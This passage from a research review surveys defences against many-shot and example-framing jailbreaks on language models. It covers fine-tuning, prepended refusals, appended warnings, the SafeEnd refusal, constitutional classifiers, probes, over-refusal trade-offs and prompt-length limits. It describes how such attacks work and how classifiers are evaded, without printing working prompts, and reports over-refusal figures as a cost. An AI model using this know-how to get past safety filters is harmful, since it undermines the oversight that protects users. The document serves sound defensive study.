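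The comparison is not entirely fair to example framing, because a prompt full of examples is written in advance, while someone who escalates can read each reply and adjust the next message. The number of examples behind these figures is also uncertain. Escalation against GPT-4o succeeded on every AdvBench request but on fewer than half of those in HarmBench, which is odd because examples scored almost the same on both. Still, the number of examples can't easily explain a gap of 36 to 90 percentage points, given that success rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 stayed near 10% even with 256 examples.

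The gap also bears on whether it matters who wrote the earlier turns. During escalation, the model wrote the assistant's turns itself. But an invented copy of that conversation could reach the model as the same tokens, and the model would be just as likely to comply.

The advantage of escalation must then come from what the transcript contains. The model wrote the assistant turns, so they sound like it, and they lead up to the final request instead of answering unrelated ones. If Ye and colleagues are right about style, the first difference could matter a good deal, although Chen and colleagues did not test the two differences separately.

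## Training the model, or adding text to the prompt, as a defence

To make a model resist example exchanges, a developer can train it further or add text to each prompt. Anthropic tried both on its own models in 2024. Training increased the number of examples an attacker needed, but adding more examples still made attacks more likely to succeed. Adding a short warning to the prompt worked far better, cutting the attack success rate on Claude 2.0 from 61% to 2%. Other researchers have since had more success with training and have found an even simpler text to add, though their tests leave some important gaps.

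### More of the usual training

To test whether ordinary safety training would eventually solve the problem, Anthropic measured the curve for restricted answers at several points during supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Both kinds of training raised the intercept, making restricted answers less probable at the start of the curve, but neither flattened the slope.

Because the slope is unchanged, adding examples continues to make restricted answers more probable, so the attack still works but needs a longer prompt. That may be enough to protect a model with a short context window, because the longer prompt would not fit. Anthropic doubted that this defence would work in the long term, since combining example exchanges with another jailbreak can lower the intercept again. Limiting prompt length would be the simplest way to prevent the many-shot attack entirely, as Anthropic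 acknowledged in its web post, but users would lose the benefits of long inputs.

Reinforcement learning can also change how widely a model spreads probability over possible words, which could make any particular answer look less likely. Anthropic tested this explanation by varying the temperature, the setting that controls the spread. Even the best setting lowered the intercept by only a small fraction of its rise during training, so most of the rise must have another cause.

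### Training on the attack itself

The company then added example framing to the training data. For supervised fine-tuning, it built prompts with one to ten example exchanges whose questions and answers could each be harmless or harmful. The final question could also be either, but the final answer was always acceptable. It then tested the model on prompts with up to 30 examples.

The intercept rose but the slope hardly changed, even after about a billion tokens of training. Reinforcement learning had the same result when Anthropic started from an early version of Claude Instant and replaced the usual safety prompts with attack prompts of up to ten examples. Using attack prompts for as much as half of the training prompts made no qualitative difference.

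In the fine-tuned model, examples of good answers no longer made further good answers more probable, while examples of harmful answers worked as before. Anthropic suggests that the model had already learned what good answers in this data looked like, so the examples added nothing. The test used the same kind of answers as the training, so it can't show whether fine-tuning damaged the model's ability to learn a new task from a prompt.

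Anthropic concluded that a lasting fix would have to flatten the slope or raise the floor, K. None of its training had flattened the slope, and none noticeably moved the floor either. The company did not rule out that a different kind of training would work, but expected that avoiding side effects would be difficult.

### A flatter slope

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, reported that fine-tuning could flatten the slope after all. Panickssery had also worked on Anthropic's paper. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on only about 4,000 examples. Some were attack prompts of 8 to 65 exchanges, and each prompt ended with the assistant refusing a harmful question or answering a harmless one without insults. The rest were ordinary conversations and a few number-sequence puzzles, included to preserve the model's ability to learn from examples.

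Half of the attack prompts used invented tags in place of the official user and assistant tags. This prepared the model for use with input sanitisation, in which a service strips the official tags from user input, so attackers have to invent their own.

They tested the model on three sets of harmful questions and one set of harmless questions preceded by insulting examples. Most prompts contained 48 examples. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo judged whether each reply was appropriate, and the table gives the average of their two figures.

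| Test set | Original model | Original model, invented tags | Fine-tuned model | Fine-tuned model, invented tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, set 1 | 55% | 99% | 98% | 97.5% |
| Harmful questions, set 2 | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful questions, set 3 | 78.5% | 100% | 96% | 99.5% |
| Insulting examples | 3.5% | 36.5% | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Fine-tuning made the most difference on insults, the test closest to vulgar text. On harmful questions, forcing the attacker to use invented tags worked about as well as fine-tuning. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect this is partly because such a small model can't interpret unfamiliar tags, so a larger one might not get the same protection. Changing the tags even seemed to make insulting examples more effective against Claude 2.0.

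On Ackerman and Panickssery's scale, a negative slope means that more examples make the restricted answer more probable. Fine-tuning changed the slope for insults from −0.013 to 0.001, which is practically flat. On the second and third harmful sets, the slope ended slightly above zero. On the first, it was still −0.011, and Ackerman and Panickssery project that the fine-tuned model would begin to fail at around 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. So training again only delayed the attack on that set, even though its questions came from the same source as the harmful questions in the training data.

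Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference from Anthropic's results to the invented tags, without which their fine-tuned model did not generalise beyond its training set. The length of the training prompts may matter just as much. Anthropic trained on up to ten examples and tested on up to 30, so it measured whether resistance extended to prompts longer than those used in training. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 65 and tested on up to 48. A model could learn to resist prompts of every length it was trained on and still fail to resist longer ones.

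They concede that the slope might begin to fall beyond the 8,192 tokens they worked with. They think this is unlikely because Anthropic saw no change in slope as the number of examples rose into the hundreds. But Anthropic's curves were never flat, so they don't help much in predicting whether a flat curve would stay flat. Kim and colleagues have since run Llama models on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, so a longer test should be feasible.

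The fine-tuned model seems to have kept its useful in-context learning. It did about as well as the original on a task where it had to work out from examples alone that it should turn a string of ones and zeros into a string of "odds" and "evens". It also declined fewer harmless requests than the original, and its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, hardly changed. In long ordinary conversations, however, the judges preferred the original model's replies by more than two to one. The fine-tuned model explained less and used fewer lists.

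The odd-and-even task is a narrow test. The training teaches a model to ignore the tone of earlier replies when they are insulting, but Ackerman and Panickssery did not check whether a trained model would still pick up a rude tone when a user legitimately wanted one, such as a comedy writer who supplies five put-downs and asks for a sixth.

The researchers also tried training the model to predict the fake assistant's replies as well as the final answer. This flattened the slope very effectively, but they abandoned it because the model might have been learning to write the harmful replies itself.

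### Training aimed at other attacks

Chen and colleagues tested two training methods meant to defend against harmful conversations that develop over several turns. MTSA applies reinforcement learning to attacks found in repeated rounds of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to break a model). MUSE searches for successful attack conversations and then trains the model to prefer safe replies.

MTSA and MUSE both made example framing less effective, but neither stopped it. On HarmBench, MTSA reduced the attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 63.5% to 28.0%, and MUSE reduced it to 25.0%. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the rate fell from 39.5% to 16.5% with MTSA and to 14.5% with MUSE.

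Both defences had substantial drawbacks. Llama's score on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, fell from 78.1 to 74.8 with MTSA and 75.8 with MUSE. Qwen's score on GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions, fell from 42.0 to 36.5 with MTSA and 38.0 with MUSE. MUSE also raised Llama's over-refusal rate from 9% to 28% on XSTest, a set of safe requests that look harmful, and from 8% to 17% on OKTest, another set of harmless questions. Chen and colleagues give no over-refusal figures for MTSA.

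The results also don't show how the trained models respond as the number of examples grows, so it is unclear whether either method changed the slope of that relationship. MTSA reduced the success rates of all four attacks against Llama by 55% to 58% on both test sets. This range is surprisingly narrow for attacks that work in quite different ways, so an independent replication would be useful.

Models that reason before they answer may resist many-shot prompts better. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), a study from OpenAI, varied the length of these prompts and the amount of computation the model spent on its answer. On requests for help with misuse, OpenAI's early reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini were only slightly susceptible.

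### Refusals placed before the prompt

Examples can also demonstrate refusal. Wei and colleagues proposed this defence in the same paper as their attack. The developer inserts one or two exchanges in which an assistant declines a harmful request, and the user's message follows. Their theorem suggests that a few should be enough. To bring the average harmfulness of the answer within ε of the safe source's level, it is sufficient to have

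k ≥ (1/Δ)(ln 2 + ln(1/(1 − λ)) + ln(1/ε))

refusals. In a safety-trained model λ is close to zero, so the middle term almost vanishes. With Δ at 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, three refusals are enough. In the opposite direction, an attacker needed 17 harmful examples when λ was one in a million. In one of their experiments, the defence reduced the success of an attack that uses machine-generated strings from 21% to 0% on Llama 2.

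This version of the theorem assumes that the prompt contains no harmful examples. If it does contain them, each refusal in the mixture model cancels roughly one, and an attacker can easily add more. Anthropic's test fits that prediction. When the company placed 20 harmful questions, each with a refusal from Claude 2.0, in front of prompts containing 205 harmful examples, the attack's success rate fell only from 61% to 54%. More refusals might have helped, but Anthropic considered a defence that has to grow with the attack impractical.

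(In the main text, Anthropic describes the test questions as coming from its deception category, and in an appendix as coming from all its categories. The appendix is probably right. In the main test, 205 examples succeeded 72.7% of the time on deception but about 59% of the time across the four categories, which is much closer to 61%.)

A developer can also choose refusals to suit the prompt. *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (2025) describes a system that retrieves the most relevant safety examples from a library. Four examples brought the attacks' average success rate below 10% on Llama 3.1, Qwen and Mistral models. If a new attack appears, the developer can add a few examples aimed at it, and the system can find them even in a library of 50,000. But the test used simulations of jailbreaks that circulate online, so it doesn't show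 that four refusals could counter 205 harmful examples.

Adding examples of the assistant helping with harmless requests has a less predictable effect. *What do safety-aligned LLMs learn from mixed compliance demonstrations?*, a study from 2026, tested four models on a mix of these examples and harmful ones. Depending on the model, the harmless examples made it less or more likely to comply with a harmful request. A business that starts every conversation with a few harmless examples therefore can't assume that they make its assistant safer.

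### Warnings before and after

Anthropic's more successful defence was to add instructions before and after the prompt. In the opening paragraph, Anthropic warned Claude 2.0 that the coming question might be an attempt to trick it into going against its values and invited it to refuse in that case, but added that the question might be harmless. In a single sentence after the prompt, Anthropic told the model to reply only if this did not conflict with its principles. With 205 harmful examples in the prompt, the instructions cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. The rate also stayed low in shorter prompts.

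Position could explain much of why the warning worked better than the example refusals. The refusals came only at the start, with 205 harmful examples between them and the final question, while part of the warning came at the very end. Anthropic did not report results for either half of the warning alone, or for refusals placed last, so the comparison does not establish that telling a model to be careful works better than showing it how to refuse.

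The company also left it to future work to measure how often the warned model refused harmless requests. Without that measurement, a defence that made Claude 2.0 refuse everything would have scored just as well.

In its web post, Anthropic describes the result differently. It attributes the fall from 61% to 2% to one of several methods involving "classification and modification of the prompt" before the model receives it. This is almost certainly the same experiment, because the figures match. Adding a warning does modify the prompt, but Anthropic's paper describes no classifier that examined the prompts. The only one in the experiment scored the replies.

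Anthropic may have been thinking of a public version in which a classifier picks out suspicious prompts and only those receive the warning. Its post compares its methods to an earlier system that identified questions about elections and added context to them. The 2% figure is evidence that the warning works, but it doesn't show whether a classifier can recognise the attack.

### One refusal at the end

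In May 2026 Chen and colleagues directly tested how the position of added text in the prompt affects the defence. Their defence, SafeEnd, adds one fixed exchange in which a user asks how to bypass security checks and the assistant briefly declines. The table shows the success of example framing on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with this exchange at different points in the prompt.

| Position of the refusal | HarmBench | AdvBench |
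|---|---|---|
| No refusal added | 63.5% | 74.8% |
| At the start | 58.0% | 69.0% |
| Among the harmful examples | 42.5% | 51.2% |
| After the user's request | 4.2% | 4.5% |

Ten refusals used in the manner of Wei and colleagues did only slightly better than one at the start, with attack success rates of 55.0% on HarmBench and 65.0% on AdvBench. SafeEnd, which puts the refusal at the end, lowered the HarmBench rate to 3.5% on Qwen. On GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rate fell from about 10% to between 4% and 5%. SafeEnd also remained effective on the four models that Chen and colleagues tested with up to 256 harmful examples. The success rates of gradual escalation and X-Teaming fell to zero on every model and test set, including one where escalation had succeeded every time.

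The measured side effects were very small. Across seven benchmarks and four models, no score fell by more than 0.7 points. Over-refusal on XSTest rose from 9.0% to 9.2% on Llama and from 19.3% to 19.7% on Qwen. The largest increase was on OKTest, where Qwen's rate doubled from 1.6% to 3.2%.

Chen and colleagues, who treat examples as temporary fine-tuning, explain the effect by saying that the harmful examples push the model's internal representation of the request in one direction and the refusal pushes it back. As stated, this can't be right, because a model like Llama processes text from left to right, so the representation of each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. A refusal that comes after the request can influence what the model computes next, but it can't change the representation of the request.

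The formula also adds the two effects together, so it doesn't explain why the same refusal would work at the end but fail at the start. The measurements may still be sound. A simpler explanation would be that the model gives most weight to the latest example.

### What is the model replying to?

A chat model normally answers the user's most recent question. With SafeEnd, the most recent question in the prompt is about security checks and already has an answer. The model might still answer or refuse the user's real request, but it might also repeat the preceding refusal or say something about security. LlamaGuard-3 would probably label the reply safe unless the model complied with the request. The attack success rate therefore can't distinguish a refusal of the user's request from a reply that overlooks it. This is worth checking because the rate is zero against two strong attacks.

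The capability scores rule out the worst version of this problem, in which the model ignores the user. Chen and colleagues used the same exchange on every benchmark, and the model scored 77.8 on GSM8K with the defence and 78.1 without it, so it evidently still answers ordinary questions.

The over-refusal tests were not designed for honest prompts built from sensitive examples. The forum moderator's prompt would contain twenty labelled insults, then the insults that still need labels, then an example of a refusal. If the model gives most weight to the last example, it might refuse to label the remaining insults.

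Chen and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows about the defence either, and they list more adaptive adversaries as future work. The added exchange is always the same and its wording is public, so an attacker can write a prompt that accounts for it. The same is true of Anthropic's warning. Ackerman and Panickssery went a little further by testing invented tags, which represent an attacker's response to input sanitisation.

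Someone with the programming access to supply harmful examples may also control everything else the application sends, and would have no reason to add a refusal to the prompt. The company that runs the model would have to add it to every customer's requests, including harmless ones such as those from a shop that uses polite exchanges about parcels as its examples.

### Could an adult-fiction service use these defences?

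A service for adult fiction would want its model to write explicit scenes between adults and to refuse any sexual scene involving a minor, no matter how many examples came before the request. OpenAI's October 2025 rules do not allow a business to enable explicit scenes, so the service would need a model from another developer. None of these studies tested a defence on both kinds of request.

SafeEnd might make a model refuse too much. Chen and colleagues expect a refusal about computer security to work against harmful requests of every kind, because safety training leads a model to treat them all similarly. If they are right, the refusal could also make the model decline the scenes that the service exists to provide. The service could instead use an example of the model refusing something the service bans, but this narrower example might give less protection against other requests.

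A warning seems easier to adapt, because it can state the service's own rules about what to write and refuse. It is unknown whether a model would follow such specific rules after a long run of contrary examples, since Anthropic's warning referred only to the model's general values and principles.

A service that runs an open model could also follow Ackerman and Panickssery's approach and train the model on prompts in which explicit examples are followed sometimes by another permitted scene and sometimes by a refusal. It could not responsibly write examples containing sexual content about minors, so it would have to rely on refusals carrying over from other subjects to the content it most needs to block. There is some evidence that they can, because the fine-tuned Llama model also resisted examples from two sets of harmful questions that were not in its training data.

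## Filters on the prompt, the reply and the whole conversation

A developer can also leave the model as it is and have a classifier check its input or output. If the classifier catches the restricted text, the user never receives it, even if the examples got the model to write it. How well this works against example framing depends first on which text the classifier reads.

### One prompt, three filters

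Suppose a company offers a writing model through an API and bans explicit scenes. A customer sends a prompt with twelve invented exchanges in which an assistant writes such scenes about adult couples. The last message only asks for one more, set in a ski lodge.

A filter that checks only the last message finds a request for a story set in a ski lodge and lets it through. Making this filter more accurate wouldn't help, because the objectionable text is elsewhere in the prompt.

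A filter on the full prompt also covers the twelve scenes, and even a mediocre one would probably flag them. It can stop the request before the model replies. But it checks only what the customer sent, so it can block a request that the model might have refused anyway or answered with a story that isn't explicit. It could also stop the novelist with her three love scenes, or a translator whose work OpenAI's rules allow.

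A filter on the reply reads only the new scene. It can block an explicit scene whether the customer used twelve examples, two hundred or a direct request, and it lets a tame scene through. But the reply often lacks the facts that decide whether it is allowed. An explicit passage that the model translated looks the same as one it invented, and a roast that the balding professor asked for looks like unprovoked abuse. A character's age may appear only in the prompt, so a reply filter could miss a scene that falls under the absolute ban.

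A filter on the reply processes far less text than a filter on the full prompt. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai and found an average of 19,323 input tokens for every 607 reply tokens, a ratio of about 32 to 1.

### Anthropic's first system

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic combined a filter on the full prompt with a filter on the reply. They began with a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content to block and to allow. A helpful-only model then wrote requests and replies for each kind, and the researchers translated and reworded these and wrapped them in known jailbreaks to produce more examples. They then fine-tuned language models to tell the content to block from the content to allow.

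The prompt filter's instructions cover every turn of the dialogue, both the user's and the assistant's, so they also cover invented example exchanges. After each token, the reply filter scores how likely the complete reply is to be harmful, and the service cuts the reply off when the score passes a threshold. Sharma and colleagues expected the reply filter to deal with many-shot prompts and the prompt filter to catch attempts to get around the reply filter.

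The researchers invited 405 people to test a prototype by looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most questions in a domain. The reward was up to $15,000 for answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 of those invited took an active part and, by the researchers' estimate, together spent more than 3,000 hours on it. No report answered all ten questions in even half the detail an unrestricted model gives.

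Participants tried few-shot prompts, among other methods, but none of the successful attacks used many-shot prompting. The best attempts mostly reworded the question into something innocuous or drew out very long answers that scored well because of their length. This is encouraging evidence about example framing, although Sharma and colleagues don't say how many people seriously tried long runs of examples. The prototype was far too strict for ordinary use, since it refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic.

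A later version, which covered only chemical weapons, was much more practical. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It required 23.7% more computation and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

Sharma and colleagues also measured what each filter contributed, using a sample of prompts from the contest. Without filters, 14% of the prompts succeeded. The prompt filter reduced this to 2%, and adding the reply filter reduced it to 0.5%. The unfiltered rate was low even though these were real attacks, probably because many participants had reworded their questions so heavily that the answers were of little use. An unrestricted model gave a successful answer to only 16% of the same prompts.

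### Reading the reply with its prompt

A prompt and a reply can each look harmless alone but be harmful together, so filters that check them separately can miss the harm. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with an "exchange classifier" that checks the reply against the full conversation as the model writes it. In fiction, this would let the filter connect a character in the reply with an age given many turns earlier.

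The exchange classifier took about 50% more compute to run than the older pair of filters, so Cunningham and colleagues put screening that needs less compute in front of it. In the final system, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the guarded model already computes while processing the conversation. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier also examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores with nearly equal weight.

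During training, the probe's scores were averaged over 16 tokens at a time so that a single odd token would not get a whole exchange flagged. Averaging would also be useful in a filter for vulgar text, where one curse word in a long reply usually means very little.

The table compares four versions. An attack counts as a serious breach if it got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, each in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

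| System | Computing cost, relative to the older design | Serious breaches per million attempts | Share of traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply filters | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The saving in cost is large and convincing. Anthropic puts the final system's extra computing at roughly 1%, compared with 23.7% for the original.

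The improvement in security is harder to judge, because the last row rests on one breach in about 198,000 attempts. The exchange classifier's rate would have produced about two, so the final system may be no more secure. But the three newer systems together had eight breaches in about 993,000 attempts, and the older system's rate would have produced about 19. Some of the questions and payments changed between rounds, but a gap that large is probably not luck. Experts outside the bounty programme still found universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, using automated tools and considerable effort.

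Anthropic's summary overstates the fall in refusals of harmless queries, which it gives as 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. In Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison, the older design refused 0.073% of traffic, so the fall was about a third, and two of the intermediate systems refused less than the final one. They also count refusals of harmful queries in the 0.05%, so it is closer to an upper limit on false alarms than a measurement of them.

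The main uncertainty with many-shot prompts is whether filters still work at that length. Cunningham and colleagues limited conversations to 20,000 tokens when they compared probes with other classifiers, while Anthropic's longest many-shot prompts in 2024 had nearly 70,000. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which covers similar probes for Google's models, lists errors on long and short inputs separately and uses long attacks only for testing. This is a sensible way to check whether a filter trained on short conversations still works on a prompt with 200 examples.

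### Rare violations and false alarms

When few conversations break the rules, even an accurate filter can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 conversation in 1,000 breaks the rules, and a filter catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In 100,000 conversations, it would catch 95 of the 100 that break the rules and wrongly flag 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones, or about 10.5 false alarms for each correct one.

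The result depends heavily on how common violations are. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) reports harassment in 0.88% of conversations in production traffic. Its tests, however, used 200 conversations that an existing system had flagged and 1,000 that it had not, so about one in six were flagged. The table applies the invented filter to all three rates.

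| Share that breaks the rules | True alarms per 100,000 | False alarms per 100,000 | False alarms for each true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95 | 999 | 10.5 |
| 0.88% | 836 | 991 | 1.2 |
| 1 in 6 | 15,833 | 833 | 0.05 |

About 19 of every 20 alarms from this filter would be correct on the test set, but more than half would be mistakes on real harassment traffic. The study reweighted its results to match production traffic because of this difference. A precision figure for a moderation model means little without the share of violations in the test set.

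Two stages help with this. Suppose the first stage sends 5.5% of traffic to the second, as Cunningham and colleagues' probe did, and that this traffic includes all 100 bad conversations in the first row. The second stage then judges only 5,500 conversations. With the same error rates as before, it would raise 95 true alarms and 54 false ones.

That calculation is optimistic, because the harmless conversations that reach the second stage are the ones that look most suspicious, so the second stage would probably flag more than 1% of them. Combining stages helps most when they make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores correlated less with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores did with each other, which is one reason to combine a probe with a classifier.

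The same arithmetic shows why a filter for abuse or erotica is unlikely to refuse only 0.05% of traffic. If 0.88% of conversations contain harassment, a filter that catches 95% of them will flag 0.84% of all conversations, about 17 times as many, even with no false positives. Weapons filters can refuse so little traffic partly because few people ask about weapons.

### From weapons to sexual and abusive text

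Both generations of Constitutional Classifiers were built to block dangerous weapons information. The chemical-weapons version wasn't trained to recognise other harms, such as plans for a bank robbery, so it would need new rules and new data to catch erotica. *Classifier Fallback & Billing* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) lists automatic checks on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for offensive cybersecurity, biology and attempts to extract the model's thinking, but none for sexual text. Anthropic may use other filters, or rely on the model's own refusals.

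The general design should carry over, since a filter can read a reply alongside its prompt whatever the subject. Definitions are a bigger problem, because no list separates a suggestive train story from an explicit one, whereas the chemical-weapons rules can refer to an international treaty's lists of controlled substances.

Moderation systems try to solve this with longer definitions. In *Improving Labeling Consistency*, each category has written criteria, notes on borderline cases, and examples of what does and doesn't belong. A language model reads the whole conversation, checks it against the criteria, and revises its answer if a note or example contradicts that answer. It then counts the conversation as a violation if either the intent or the content qualifies.

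Under that last rule, the system could flag the forum moderator because her prompt contains twenty insults, even though her intent is plainly harmless. That would depend on whether the notes on borderline cases exempt text that a user supplies for labelling.

Filters also tend to make more errors on questions close to the forbidden subject. Sharma and colleagues' filters wrongly flagged 1.5% of questions from a general chemistry test but 26% of those from a test for specialists. On real users' chemistry questions, they blocked 3.4% in addition to those the model itself refused, about nine times the increase on ordinary traffic.

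For erotica, the nearby subjects include sexual health and ordinary love stories. A woman who asks why sex has become painful after childbirth needs some of the words used in the ski-lodge scene. For abuse, they include writing by and about people targeted by slurs. A gay man's memoir may quote what his classmates called him, and a poet may use the same word with pride. If most of a filter's training examples containing that word were abusive, it would probably flag both works.

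An average error rate can hide a much higher rate of false alarms on some topics. Suppose 2% of conversations concern sexual health, and a filter wrongly flags a tenth of them but only 0.8% of other harmless conversations. Its overall false-alarm rate is about 1%, even though it blocks one in ten people asking about sexual health. A developer would need to measure false-alarm rates separately for sexual health, fiction and minority writing to notice the problem.

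Clear rules about what to allow seem to help a lot. When Sharma and colleagues trained filters on data about harmless subjects, such as cooking and school chemistry, detection improved by over 40% with false alarms held to the same limit. A filter for erotica could use a similar list of harmless subjects, including contraception, medical symptoms and love scenes that stay within the rules.

They also got better filters by starting from a model without refusal training. They suspect that refusal training gives a model a broad definition of harm, which then interferes with a narrower one. A model trained to avoid sexual text in general might likewise be a poor starting point for a filter that has to tell a clinical description from an erotic one.

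Anthropic's experience with biology shows how much the definition can matter. When it released Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all biology queries and sent them to a less capable model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that "What is protein?" was enough to trigger the switch. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in August the company rewrote the rules to detail which harmless uses were exempt, retrained the classifier, and cut these switches by about 85%. Because the original filter was so broad, the drop is better evidence of how much it overblocked than of how accurate the new filter is.

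This overshooting is deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", in which filters block requests that are probably harmless in order to miss fewer dangerous ones. That makes sense when a miss could help someone build a weapon, but much less sense for scenes between adults, where a miss usually means that an adult reads something a little more explicit than the rules allow.

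Sexual content involving minors justifies a wide margin, so a service that also filters content needing a narrower one would need separate filters with separate thresholds. The wide margin would still catch some people writing about abuse they suffered as children, so the service should be very careful about penalizing users whom the filter flags. It also could not train that filter as Anthropic did, on harmful replies written by a model, because nobody could responsibly generate them.

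The weapons filters' switch to a less capable model also suits erotica badly. It works for biology because the weaker model has less dangerous knowledge to reveal, but a weaker model can still write an explicit scene, so the service would have to refuse or offer a tamer version instead. An adult service might set the filter's threshold using proof of age or the age prediction it already has.

The other is cutting off a reply partway through. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, harmful information had already appeared before the cut in 1.17% of jailbreak attempts. The first few sentences of a weapons recipe are often useless without the rest, but those of an explicit scene may already break the rule. To prevent this, a service would have to hold back some text until the filter had checked it, which slows replies.

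False alarms can waste users' time and money. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that if a block interrupts a reply, customers pay for the input and any text that had already appeared. If the block comes before the reply starts, they pay only in three categories, including biology, where the company says its false-positive rates were lowest as of September 2026.

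### Limiting the length of prompts

A service could avoid much of this difficulty by refusing long prompts, the simplest remedy that Anthropic considered. The service would not have to define erotica or judge intent, but choosing a length limit would be hard.

If each example takes 300 tokens, an input limit set at the Claude.ai average of 19,323 tokens would allow about 64 examples. With that many, Claude 2.0 answered up to 37% of the restricted requests in a category. Keeping an attacker to eight examples would require a limit of about 2,400 tokens, an eighth of the average input. Even then, eight insulting examples would be enough to change the tone of a model like Claude 2.0.

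A limit of 2,400 tokens is about 1,800 words in English. The novelist's three love scenes might not fit, and nobody could ask for comments on a full chapter. The limit would also restrict long conversations, because each request includes the earlier turns. A few enormous inputs probably raise the average, so a limit near 19,000 tokens might affect only a minority of requests, but that minority would include most of the requests for which people want a long context window.

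Limiting the number of assistant turns would interfere less with people who use long documents. But counting only official turns would miss examples with other labels, which also worked on Claude 2.0.

A service that already has a two-stage filter could take the less drastic step of sending every unusually long prompt to the second stage, regardless of its first-stage score. Checking long prompts would then take more computation, but the novelist could still submit her chapter.
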